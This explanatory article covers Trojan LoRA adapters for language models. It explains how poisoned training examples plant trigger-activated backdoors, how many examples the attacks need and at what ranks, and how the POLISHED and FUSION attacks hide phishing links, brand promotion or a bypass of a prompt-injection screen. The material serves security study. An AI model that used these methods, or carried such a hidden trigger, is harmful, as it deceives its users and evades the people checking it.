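# Trojan adapters: hidden malicious behaviour in the fine-tuning plugins of personalized language models

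## What is a fine-tuning plugin, and why do people install ones made by strangers?

A Trojan adapter is a small add-on file for a language model that does its advertised job but also carries a hidden harmful behaviour. Adapters, sometimes called fine-tuning plugins, are the usual way to customize an open language model, one whose developer lets anyone download and run it. Anyone can make an adapter and upload it to a public website, where others can install it, often knowing nothing about its maker. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first account of how an attacker could exploit this sharing of adapters for language models.

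A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers arranged mostly in large tables called matrices, store what it has learned. A developer such as Meta or Alibaba trains these weights on a huge amount of general text and then publishes them. Other people use the published model as a base model, a starting point that they adapt for more specific uses.

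Open models often fall a little short of what a user needs, and better prompting usually doesn't fix this, according to *Beyond LoRA* (2026) by Hugging Face, whose Hub is the best-known public library of AI models. The user can instead fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. In its original form, fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. This takes enough memory to hold the model several times over and produces a new file as large as the old one. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, every fine-tuned version would take up another 350 gigabytes.

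An adapter avoids most of this expense. Training leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a small set of extra weights that act on top of them. The user stores and shares only the extra weights.

### How LoRA works

By far the commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Take a single weight matrix W from the base model. Fine-tuning amounts to adding some change to it, and ordinarily that change is a matrix just as big as W. LoRA instead builds the change by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A:

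W_new = W + sBA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number r is the rank, and s is a fixed scaling factor that sets how strongly the adapter acts; Hu and colleagues set it to a constant divided by r. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

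A LoRA is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A typical matrix, 4,096 by 4,096, has 16,777,216 entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of entries in a LoRA as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, so doubling the rank doubles the count. At rank 8, the LoRA has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, or 0.39% of the original number.

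In exchange, the adapter is limited in what it can change. When 4,096 numbers arrive at this layer, A reduces them to eight and B expands those eight into 4,096 outputs, so everything the adapter contributes at this layer depends on those eight numbers. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs only a simple change of this sort, and on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Dong and colleagues list the low rank as one of the two main difficulties for an attacker hiding something in an adapter, since the hidden behaviour and the advertised skill have to share the same few numbers.

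A LoRA file holds one such pair of matrices for each weight matrix its maker chose to adapt. At rank 4, with only two kinds of matrix adapted, a LoRA file for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hundred customized versions would take about 354 gigabytes (one copy of the base model plus a hundred small files), instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

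LoRA has plenty of rivals. Hugging Face's own software library for such methods contains more than 40, and the company's tests found that some beat LoRA on accuracy or on memory. Hardly anyone uses them. In a sample of 20,834 model descriptions on the Hub that mention exactly one such method, Hugging Face found LoRA in 98.4%. Part of the reason may be that popularity feeds on itself: vLLM, a widely used program for running models, loads adapters only in LoRA form. So nearly all the research on Trojan adapters concerns LoRAs, and a reader loses little by picturing a LoRA wherever the word "adapter" appears. (In the 2021 paper "adapter" means an older design that inserts whole extra layers into the model. Usage has since widened.)

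### Kinds of personalization module

Most shared adapters teach a model a task, a subject or a style. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives code generation, security classification and creative writing as examples from public hubs. Any number of strangers may use an adapter after its maker has trained and shared it.

Adapters can also be personalized for individual users. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) describes OPPU (One PEFT Per User), a method that gives each user a private adapter. PEFT, short for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the technical name for this family of methods. OPPU trains a LoRA on one person's history to capture that person's habits and preferences, then plugs it into a base model that all users share. Users still depend on whoever runs the training, but they don't use anyone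 else's adapter.

Per-Pcs, a 2024 follow-up from the same line of research, lets users share pieces of their personal adapters and assemble new ones from them, according to the survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024). It does this because training a full adapter for each person takes a lot of computing resources, and people are alike in some ways. Someone's "personal" adapter may then consist partly of weights trained on other people's data, so users again depend on strangers, though for pieces of an adapter rather than a whole one.

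Fine-tuning plugins are different from the plugins or apps that connect a chatbot to outside services such as a calendar or a shop. Those tool plugins leave the model's weights alone. Dong and colleagues describe the usual mechanism, in which a software framework puts a description of the tool into the prompt, the model writes a command in the required format, and the framework runs it. A fine-tuning plugin changes how the model responds and doesn't connect it to anything. If the altered model has tools, it may also use them differently.

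### How an adapter reaches a model

The simplest way to use an adapter is to download the file and load it alongside the base model. For each adapted matrix, the software adds the adapter's output to the base model's. The two sets of weights stay separate, so the user can switch the adapter off. One model can hold several adapters and switch between them, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documentation.

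A user can also merge an adapter into the base model by computing W + sBA once, storing the result and discarding the separate file. People do this because the merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA restores the original weights, but only someone who still has B and A can do this. Someone who downloads an already merged model receives one set of weights and no adapter file to examine. People also merge several adapters into one model, hoping to combine their skills, by adding up their weight changes with a coefficient that sets the strength of each.

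Companies that run models for many customers tend to load adapters on request. The server keeps one base model in memory, attaches whichever adapter each request needs, and can process requests for different adapters at the same time. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes an unnamed company that uses hundreds of adapters across hundreds of products with millions of customers, and adds that large cloud providers also store and serve their customers' adapters. OPPU would suit this setup, since each user's adapter needs to be loaded only while that user is active. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 20.7% of requests to a working image-generation service used one adapter and 1.6% used several. Those users accepted a longer wait, since requests with one adapter took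 39.2 seconds on average, compared with 23.6 seconds for requests without one.

A maker trains a LoRA for one base model. It can also work on models that other people have fine-tuned from that base, as Dong and colleagues found with Alpaca and Vicuna, two descendants of Meta's LLaMA. Pairing an adapter with the wrong model is still a common source of trouble. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports an audit of 80 randomly chosen public adapters, 40 for each of two model families, against one declared base model per family. Six passed, and the most common fault was a mismatch with the base model. Many of the rejected adapters were suitable for a neighbouring version. The audit result is not evidence of malice, but it suggests that people who pick adapters by name and description can get even basic compatibility wrong.

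### The supply of adapters, and the reasons for trusting them

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent first-hand count, a rough "hundreds of thousands" of LoRAs on the Hub in February 2026, based on the Hub's listing of models made with Hugging Face's adapter library. The May 2026 paper on token-level generalization uses the same phrase. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports just over 10,000 adapters in January 2024, so the number has grown more than tenfold in about two years. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report on the state of open source counts over 2 million public models of every kind and 13 million users, but gives no separate figure for adapters.

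Growth on this scale is unsurprising because adapters take so little effort to make. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that switching an ordinary training script to LoRA takes only two additional commands. Dong and colleagues assume that an attacker has nothing more powerful than a keen gamer's graphics card.

People install adapters made by strangers because making one, though easy, still takes examples, some hardware and some patience, while using a finished one takes none of these. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds that users see less risk in adapters than in full models. They rarely adopt a full language model from an unknown publisher, because they prefer names with a track record, such as Llama or Qwen. They are more willing to experiment with adapters, since trying one takes almost no effort and the base model still comes from a familiar developer.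 But the adapter changes the weights that produce every answer, so a reputable base model doesn't guarantee that the combination is safe.

Users also have little information when they choose an adapter. On sites that share adapters for image generators, they choose by preview pictures, titles and community ratings and have no practical way to check whether an adapter is safe, according to *Customization under Fire* (2026). The most popular adapters on these sites get hundreds of thousands of downloads, sometimes millions. Users of language models often do only a quick sanity check before they deploy a model with an adapter, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Opening the adapter file helps little, because it contains only matrices of numbers, and nobody can tell what they do by looking at them.

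It is less clear that strangers' adapters are worth having. Liu, Je and colleagues collected 958 user-made LoRAs for Meta's popular Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct model and tried each on 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task to adjust how strongly the adapter acted. The best improved on the base model by more than 5% on several tasks, but few did meaningfully better than a fresh LoRA trained on the same 100 examples. Someone who has a hundred good examples is therefore often as well off training their own adapter, and much of the demand for ready-made ones presumably comes from people who lack the examples or the time.

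Hugging Face reports that about half of all models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. These figures cover models of every kind, but if adapters follow a similar pattern, a malicious one uploaded without further effort would reach almost nobody. Dong and colleagues treat popularity as a requirement for the attacker, alongside effectiveness and stealth. The adapter has to be good enough, or look good enough, for people to want it.

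### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Suppose someone publishes an adapter that makes a model better at answering patients' questions. But whenever a question mentions hay fever, and only then, the answer recommends one particular brand of nasal spray.

The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the mention of hay fever is its trigger. A trigger can be a rare code word that only the attacker would type, an everyday phrase or, as here, a topic. If it is a topic, the attacker never has to contact the victims, because they bring it up themselves. Sun and colleagues describe a backdoored model as a function that gives the model's normal output if the trigger is absent from the input and the attacker's chosen output if it is present.

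To build the backdoor, the maker takes a genuine collection of medical questions and answers and adds some questions about hay fever whose answers name the spray. The adapter learns from these poisoned examples in the same way as it learns from the genuine ones, and both shape the same matrices, A and B. Unlike malware hidden in a model file, a backdoor doesn't require the file to contain a malicious program.

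Researchers describe the result with a few standard measures. Say a tester writes 200 questions that mention hay fever, and 190 of the answers name the spray. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour, is 95%. The tester then asks 1,000 ordinary medical questions that don't mention hay fever. The model answers 820 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 82%. If ten of those 1,000 answers recommend the spray anyway, the false trigger rate is 1%.

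A high attack success rate means little without the other two numbers. An adapter that praised the spray in every answer would score 100%, but its first user would notice. Clean accuracy should be compared with that of a clean adapter trained on the same material, because 82% could be excellent or a sign of damage. The attack success rate also needs a baseline. If the spray is the market leader, a clean adapter may name it in a third of its answers about hay fever, and only mentions above that rate are due to the attack.

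The false trigger rate depends heavily on which ordinary questions the tester picks. Questions about broken ankles will hardly ever set off the backdoor, but questions about pollen or sneezing might do so quite often, so testing only ankle questions makes the backdoor look more precise than it is. Attackers also want a low rate, because every stray recommendation could expose the backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method of planting backdoors in published adapters that combined a high attack success rate with a much reduced false trigger rate.

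## How does a backdoor get into an adapter, and how much poisoned data does it take?

Most research on Trojan adapters assumes that the attacker is the adapter's maker. Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* sets out a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. The maker writes or collects every training example, runs the training, tests the result as often as they like and writes the description that goes with the upload. They cannot change the base model, because its weights are public and anyone can check a copy against a published fingerprint. They also cannot alter the software the victim uses to run the model or add words to the victim's prompts, so any malicious behaviour has to be contained in the adapter's matrices A and B.

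The trigger still has to reach the model. Sometimes the attacker can send it without any special access. In Lelle's example, a developer downloads an adapter that screens incoming messages for prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system obey a stranger instead of its owner. Anyone who knows the trigger can get past the screen by including it in a message. In other cases, users type the trigger without knowing it, as with the questions about hay fever.

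An attacker can download someone else's adapter, train a backdoor into it and upload it again, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, the first version of the work that became *LoRATK*.

The victim can read every weight in the adapter and try any input on it. But they don't have the training data, and they don't know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

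A weaker attacker only poisons data. They leave some bad examples in a public dataset, or spread a rigged prompt template, and wait for an honest person to train an adapter on either one. That person still chooses the adapter's rank, the rest of the data and the length of training.

### How a few examples teach a conditional rule

Lelle's clean training set has 546 prompts, each labelled "attack" or "harmless". To poison it, Lelle copies a few of the attacks, puts a trigger in front of each copy and changes the copy's label to "harmless". The trigger is a short phrase citing one section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that set out the internet's technical standards. Lelle adds the altered copies to the training set and keeps the originals, with their correct labels.

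Training then adjusts A and B, a little at a time, to make the labels more probable. It treats all the examples alike, so what it tries to reduce is a plain sum:

total error = error on clean examples + error on poisoned examples

Few rules make both terms small. A rule that calls everything harmless would fit the poisoned examples but fail on every genuine attack. Memorizing the wording of the chosen attacks doesn't work either, because each of them also appears in its original form with the opposite label. The two copies differ only in the phrase, so a rule that fits both labels has to depend on the phrase.

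Within each pair of copies, the shared words push the model towards "attack" in one and "harmless" in the other, so their effects largely cancel. The trigger phrase appears only with the label "harmless", so the individual adjustments all strengthen the link between the two. The clean examples do little to weaken that link because they don't contain the phrase.

The resulting rule can be very compact. If h stands for the numbers that arrive at a layer, the adapter adds sBAh to the layer's output. Suppose that one row of A, called a, gives a large value when the phrase is in the prompt and a value near zero when it isn't. Suppose also that the matching column of B, called b, points in a direction that makes "harmless" more likely. Together they contribute

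s(a·h)b

which is a strong push towards "harmless" when the phrase is there and almost nothing when it is not. This is an if-then rule in the form of a multiplication, and it uses one of the adapter's r rows. On ordinary prompts it stays near zero while the other rows do the advertised job, so clean accuracy hardly suffers.

A real adapter spreads the rule less tidily, over many layers, but *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports something close to this picture in an adapter for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The adapter had two unrelated backdoors. One trigger made the model output a computer command, and the other made it write a phishing message in Chinese. Even so, about 81% of the effect's energy (squared strength) lay along a single direction, and the next direction added less than 10%.

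The trigger phrase also has an advantage over legitimate evidence because it predicts its label every time, while telling attacks from harmless prompts otherwise means weighing many weak signs. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* describes experiments with three model families and four datasets in which a single token that tended to accompany a label could dominate a LoRA's predictions. It made no difference in principle whether someone had planted the token or it had got into the data by accident. An attacker can therefore exploit fine-tuning's ordinary tendency to pick up shortcuts.

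A backdoor attack doesn't need wrong labels. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents ProAttack, a method that leaves every label correct, so checking the labels would not reveal it. The trigger is the wording of the instruction that accompanies each text, such as a question about the sentiment of a film review. The attacker gives one wording to some of the examples in a single class, say positive reviews, and a different wording to all the other examples. Because the first wording appears only with the label "positive", the trained model calls a negative review positive when the instruction uses that wording. On a standard set of film reviews, the attack succeeded every time against BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model. Clean accuracy was 91.68%, against 91.79% for a model trained normally. The tests used ordinary fine-tuned models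 rather than adapters, and this difference turned out to matter.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an Alibaba model with 1.5 billion weights, and varied only the number of poisoned examples and the random choices made in training. The test set had 116 new prompts, 60 of them attacks. The attack success rate is the share of those 60 that the adapter lets through when the phrase is placed in front of them. Where Lelle trained three adapters, the figures are averages.

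| Poisoned examples | Adapters trained | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 17 | 3 | 39.4% | 95.1% |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| 23 | 3 | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 94.8% |

With ten poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on one prompt in 60 (1.7%), the same rate as for the clean adapter. With 25, a little over 4% of the training set, it succeeded on every prompt. Clean accuracy varied without any trend, and the clean-accuracy test is so small that a single prompt changes the score by almost a point. Someone who ran the standard test on the adapter with 50 poisoned examples would have had no reason to distrust it.

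In the middle of the range, results varied widely between repeats. At 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation across the three adapters was about 22 points. Lelle attributes this to the choice of attacks to poison, since some may teach the trigger better than others. But each repeat also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate the causes. The variation would matter little to an attacker, who can train several adapters, test them all and publish the best one.

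A bigger base model made the attack easier. On Qwen 2.5 7B, which has nearly five times as many weights as the small model, five poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 26%, though the three adapters ranged from 3% to 58%. Seven examples gave 66%, ten gave 85% and fifteen gave 96%. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher. Lelle concludes that the attack needs fewer examples on models with greater capacity. This is plausible, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule.

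The attack also worked on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, though less reliably. With 25 poisoned examples, two of the three adapters had strong backdoors, but the attack succeeded only about 30% of the time on the third, bringing the average success rate to 71%. Clean accuracy did fall here, from 98.0% to 94.8% on average, though a user with no clean adapter for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

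These results come from one training set, so they don't show whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. Liu and colleagues worked with adapters that write free text instead of choosing between two labels. Their coding adapter had about 20,000 training examples and their mathematics adapter about 800. For both, they found that poisoned data amounting to 1% or 2% of the original set was enough, which is only 8 to 16 examples for the mathematics adapter.

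Liu and colleagues tried two backdoors, each triggered by a topic. One made the model write negatively about Joe Biden, and the other made it mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. With the poisoned mathematics adapter, 92.5% of answers about OpenAI mentioned Amazon, compared with none for the clean adapter, and the score for positive sentiment towards Biden fell from 76 to 32. With the poisoned coding adapter, 85% of answers about OpenAI mentioned Amazon, and the Biden score fell from 73 to 30. Both poisoned adapters still scored above the base model, Llama-2-7B, on their advertised tasks. Liu and colleagues give no false trigger rate, so it is unclear how often Amazon came up in answers about other companies.

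The number of poisoned samples can also be misleading when the training set is tiny. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that ProAttack sometimes needed only six. The original ProAttack experiments with scarce data used 16 or 24 examples per class, so six would have been a substantial part of the set.

The maker of a Trojan adapter controls the whole dataset and could poison half of it, but poisoning fewer examples disturbs the adapter's advertised skill less. Keeping the number small matters more to an attacker who can only poison data, because a dozen bad examples are easy to slip into a public collection and hard for an honest adapter maker to spot.

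### Does an adapter's small size protect anyone?

An adapter has so few numbers compared with its base model that one might expect little room for a secret. Lelle tested this by training adapters of other ranks on data with 25 poisoned examples. At rank 8 the attack succeeded 53% of the time, with close agreement among the three adapters. At rank 32 it succeeded every time, as it had at rank 16. Clean accuracy was about 95% or 96% throughout. Halving the rank from 16 to 8 therefore weakened the backdoor about as much as cutting the poisoned examples from 25 to 19, and did no damage to the main task. (It wasn't a pure test of size. Lelle kept the constant in LoRA's scaling factor fixed, so halving the rank also doubled s.)

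Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found the same tendency in a broader comparison. They trained BERT-large on six classification tasks, either adjusting all its weights or using a LoRA. The backdoor's trigger was a string of punctuation. The LoRA resisted the backdoor better on most tasks, by as much as 30%, and about equally well on one. Its advantage shrank as they raised the rank from 4 towards 512.

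Their explanation starts from the fact that a backdoor requires the model to learn to treat two nearly identical inputs differently, one with the trigger and one without. Write h and h′ for the numbers that the two inputs produce at some layer. In full fine-tuning, how much training on one input affects the model's response to the other depends on the product h·h′. When LoRA training begins, B is zero and only B can change, so the effect depends on (Ah)·(Ah′) instead. A reduces the hundreds or thousands of numbers in h to r numbers. If the trigger changes h mostly in ways that A discards, the adapter receives nearly the same numbers for both inputs, and what it learns about one also applies to the other. A higher rank discards less. This account is exact only at the start, because A also changes during training, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results departed from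 the theory for that reason. But they also found that randomly flipped labels, with no trigger, harmed the low-rank adapters more than full fine-tuning.

*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) makes a similar argument about image generators, comparing low rank to a filter that lets broad, smooth changes through and blurs sharp ones. A model that should draw a car for "a car" but a cat for "a cool car" has to learn a sharp change, and plain fine-tuning on these contradictory examples gives erratic results. The paper gives this difficulty as its reason for designing a stronger attack.

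The ProAttack researchers reached the opposite conclusion and proposed low-rank training as a defence. NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) points to a journal article on the defence that came after their 2023 paper, and Help Net Security describes how it works. The researchers reason that linking a trigger to a label normally requires changing all of a model's weights, so restricting those changes should make the link harder to form. In their tests, LoRA substantially reduced the success of ProAttack and two other attacks and mostly preserved clean accuracy. Some other methods that train few weights did about as well. When the researchers raised the rank, the attacks became more successful again.

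Low rank hindered backdoors in the ProAttack experiments and in Lelle's, yet Lelle's adapters carried perfect backdoors. Whether low rank works as a defence depends on who trains the adapter. An honest person who fine-tunes a model on data of doubtful origin can choose a low rank and probably gain some safety, but the maker of a Trojan adapter can choose rank 16 or 32. The attacker could presumably also stay at rank 8 and add more poisoned examples. Lelle did not try this, but a backdoor whose effect lies mostly along one direction should fit into eight rows.

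The kind of poisoned example probably matters as well. ProAttack's labels are correct, so an adapter can predict them from the text of the review without learning anything about the wording of the instruction. In Lelle's data, an adapter can get the poisoned examples right only by using the phrase. An adapter with little capacity would be expected to learn the association only when it needs it to fit the data. The ProAttack researchers designed their defence for correctly labelled data, and Help Net Security reports that they want further study of how well it works against false labels. Liang and colleagues changed the labels and still saw some protection, so the difference is probably one of degree. Zhao Shuai, ProAttack's first author, told Help Net Security that LoRA's role as a general-purpose defence "remains limited in practice", because the right rank depends on the task.

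Low-rank training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that training a clean LoRA on a base model that already contains a backdoor tends to leave the backdoor working. It attributes this to the adapter's changes being too weak to outweigh the response to the trigger.

A finished adapter's small file size doesn't mean it is safe to download. Lelle's rank-16 adapters were a common size and were made with the simplest possible recipe. The POLISHED and FUSION attacks by Dong and colleagues are more elaborate.

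### What sets the backdoor off

The attacker picks the trigger phrase, but the adapter may learn during training to respond to something quite different. Lelle had expected it to learn a general pattern, any technical authority followed by a section number, because that seemed more compact to store than one exact phrase. To test this, Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the test attacks and measured how many attacks got through. The Llama column averages the two adapters with strong backdoors.

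| Phrase in front of the attack | Qwen 1.5B, 25 poisoned examples | Qwen 1.5B, 50 poisoned examples | Llama 1B, 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original trigger | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 92% | 96% | 24% |
| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 90% | 25% |
| Another technical authority, with a section number | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Another technical authority, no section number | 16% | 18% | 57% |
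| A legal citation | 3% | 5% | 47% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 3% | 21% |

On Qwen, citing almost any RFC triggered the backdoor, so an attacker who trained with one RFC could use a different one later. Citations of ISO, OWASP and similar standards in the same form seldom worked, and a section number made little difference. The adapter had learned to react to the letters "RFC" followed by a number. Changing the capitalization or spacing of the original trigger didn't matter.

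This breadth developed gradually. With 20 poisoned examples, the original phrase let through 53% of the attacks, while other RFCs let through only 26%. Lelle suggests that training first stores something close to the literal phrase, then settles on the simpler feature as the signal gets stronger. The figures fit that explanation, but they come from a single adapter at each step.

Llama adapters trained on the same data reacted instead to the trigger's first word, "per". When a phrase started with "per", 90% of attacks succeeded on one of the two strong adapters and 84% on the other, compared with 10% and 6% for the remaining phrases. Even a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory" worked, because Llama splits that word into tokens, the first of which is the same "per". Attacks using the one phrase with "PER" in capitals almost always failed. Nobody knows why the two models reacted to different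 words. Lelle mentions differences in how they divide text into tokens and in how they treat rare and common words, but did not test these explanations.

A second trigger, a claim of administrator approval, behaved differently. It was about twice as long and consisted mostly of everyday English words. With 25 poisoned examples, its success rate on Qwen averaged 79%. In the adapter Lelle examined closely, replacing the verb or the final code barely weakened the trigger, but putting the whole phrase in capitals cut its success rate from 82% to 42%. No unrelated phrase worked more than 3% of the time. This adapter seems to have learned a combination of words, possibly because the phrase contained no single rare word that could serve as the trigger.

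These differences affect how likely a backdoor is to go off by accident. A real message that cites an RFC would set off the Qwen backdoor, whoever wrote it. Few people would notice, because most such messages are harmless and the backdoor labels them "harmless". The error would show only if a real attack mentioned an RFC. An accident is easier to notice when the backdoor inserts a brand name. Attackers can limit accidents by testing before they publish, but they can't fully predict from the trigger phrase alone how a given base model will respond to it.

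Triggers can also be more elaborate than a single phrase or topic. *LoRAScan* (2026) lists several kinds from earlier work on language models. The trigger can be a piece of context, such as the year stated in the prompt. One model can also contain several triggers, each of which works alone. A composite trigger has parts scattered through the prompt and works only when all of them are present. Composite triggers should rarely go off by accident, and someone who tests one part alone will see nothing unusual.

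### Where the backdoor sits

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using four kinds of matrix called Q, K, V and O. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. An adapter can have its own pair of thin matrices for each of these, so researchers can remove one kind and see how that affects the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues deleted different parts of their poisoned mathematics adapters. The full adapter put Amazon into 92.5% of its answers about OpenAI. Deleting the feed-forward parts reduced this to 35%, while deleting any one kind of attention part left it at 75% or more. With the feed-forward parts deleted, the mathematics score was about 0.30, as it was for a clean adapter. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the backdoor and the mathematics skill are in largely separate parts of the adapter, which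 gave them the idea of adding a ready-made backdoor to a finished adapter by merging.

The Biden results are less clear-cut. Deleting the feed-forward pieces raised the positive score from 32 to 69, close to the 76 of a clean adapter. But deleting the V pieces raised it to 63 and deleting the O pieces to 59, so attention was involved too. Feed-forward matrices are also bigger than attention matrices, so deleting their pieces removes more of the adapter. The mathematics adapter added less than three points to the base model's score, so there was little improvement for a deletion to undo.

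Lelle used a finer method, activation patching. Lelle ran a clean adapter on inputs containing the trigger and recorded the outputs of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers, then ran the poisoned adapter on the same inputs with those recorded outputs replacing its own. If the attack stopped working, the backdoor depended on those matrices. Lelle moved this four-layer window through all 28 layers of Qwen 1.5B, testing two kinds of feed-forward matrix and one kind of attention matrix.

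| Outputs replaced with clean ones | Lowest attack success rate | Layers where this happened | Windows below 30% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | – | – |
| V (attention) | 47% | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |
| Gate (feed-forward) | 10% | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Down (feed-forward) | 3% | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |

The "down" matrix writes the result of the feed-forward part back into the main stream of numbers running through the model. Replacing its output in the right place nearly abolished the backdoor, even though poisoning had changed the "gate" matrices more. Lelle found that the adapter's changes to the gate matrices were 2.9% larger in poisoned adapters than in clean ones, while its changes to the down matrices were 1.9% larger. An earlier version of the work had singled out the gate matrices because of such figures, but the patching experiment overturned that conclusion.

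The experiment compares only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, on 30 inputs. Before any patching, 73% of the attacks succeeded, although all 60 attacks in the test set had succeeded with the same adapter. Lelle attributes the gap to the smaller sample, but any selection from those 60 would also have scored 100%, so either the inputs came from elsewhere or something in the set-up differed. Lelle also calls the V matrices "causally uninvolved", which seems too strong when patching them could lower the rate to 47%.

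Still, the two studies agree on the feed-forward part, even though they used different base models, tasks, triggers and methods. Their results don't show that an adapter with only attention matrices is safe, because both experiments interfered with adapters after training had already spread the backdoor over every kind of matrix. If only attention matrices were available, training might put the backdoor there. Lelle leaves that test to future work.

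## What did the first study of Trojan plugins find?

Dong and colleagues released their study as a preprint in December 2023 and presented the final version at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2025. The attacker in their study wants an adapter that produces a chosen output when the trigger appears, behaves normally otherwise so that people who test it find nothing odd, and is good enough to attract downloads.

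They write the first two aims as formulas. Let F_c be the base model with a clean adapter and F_m the same model with the Trojan adapter. For an ordinary input x, whose normal answer is y, the attacker wants

F_m(x) ≈ F_c(x) and F_m(A(x)) = o(y)

Here A adds the trigger to the input, and o turns the normal answer into the attacker's version, for example by adding a link. Popularity has no formula of its own. Testing it directly would have meant publishing a working Trojan adapter and counting its victims, so the study measures answer quality instead.

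The attacker chooses a trigger by working out what people will want from the adapter. Users of a translation adapter tend to open with the same few words, and users of a medical one will ask for a drug. The attacker can make the trigger more likely to appear by promoting the adapter on social media, planting the trigger in documents that victims are likely to give the model, or recommending a particular phrase in the adapter's description. According to the slides for the conference talk by Dong and colleagues, an attack takes only about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

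Other researchers had already backdoored adapters for BERT, but only to make it misclassify texts. Dong and colleagues attacked models that write free text and operate software. They used LLaMA, in versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights, and ChatGLM2, a Chinese-English model with 6 billion. Both date from 2023 and are now several generations old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models. The final version of the study adds that the simplest attack also worked well on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but gives no figures. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports backdoors in Qwen 2.5, so the general weakness has lasted. In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei reports an attack that switches off a model's safeguards when a trigger appears, with a 16% better success rate than earlier adapter attacks.

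### POLISHED: making poisoned examples read naturally

Dong and colleagues used a crude attack as a baseline. They took ordinary questions and answers, added a fixed trigger sentence to some of the questions and a fixed target sentence to the matching answers, and trained an adapter on the result. In one example, the user asks how to build a PC and adds "Please tell me more about that." The answer gives sensible instructions and ends by directing the user to a phishing site.

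They saw two weaknesses in this attack. The adapter has to memorize sentences that have little to do with the surrounding text, which is hard for an adapter with few weights. The attacker's data also limits how useful the adapter is, so people may not want to use it.

The POLISHED attack is for an attacker who has a suitable dataset. The attacker gives the crude examples to a stronger model, GPT-3.5 in the study, and asks it to rewrite them so that the additions fit in. The question about the PC becomes a request for websites or other references on building one, and the answer introduces the phishing link as a reputable site with step-by-step guides. The stronger model can either rework the existing answer or write a new one, and both options cost less than $20 per dataset.

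Dong and colleagues hoped the adapter would then learn the link as knowledge about the subject rather than as a stray sentence. They also hoped it would pick up some of GPT-3.5's better writing and so become more attractive to download. Rewriting also changes the trigger from one fixed sentence to a kind of request that users can phrase in many ways.

### FUSION: adding a backdoor to an honest adapter

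The FUSION attack is for someone who has no such dataset but can download an honest adapter that people already want. The attacker trains a second adapter on general instructions unrelated to the honest adapter's task, and makes it learn the backdoor much too strongly. The clean examples score the model on every word of the answer, as in ordinary training, but the poisoned examples score it only on the target sentence, so the rest of the answer doesn't compete with that sentence. Dong and colleagues call the result over-poisoned. It would be a poor Trojan adapter by itself, because it can produce the target sentence even without the trigger.

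The attacker then adds its weight changes to those of the honest adapter:

Δ_Trojan = Δ_over-poisoned + Δ_honest

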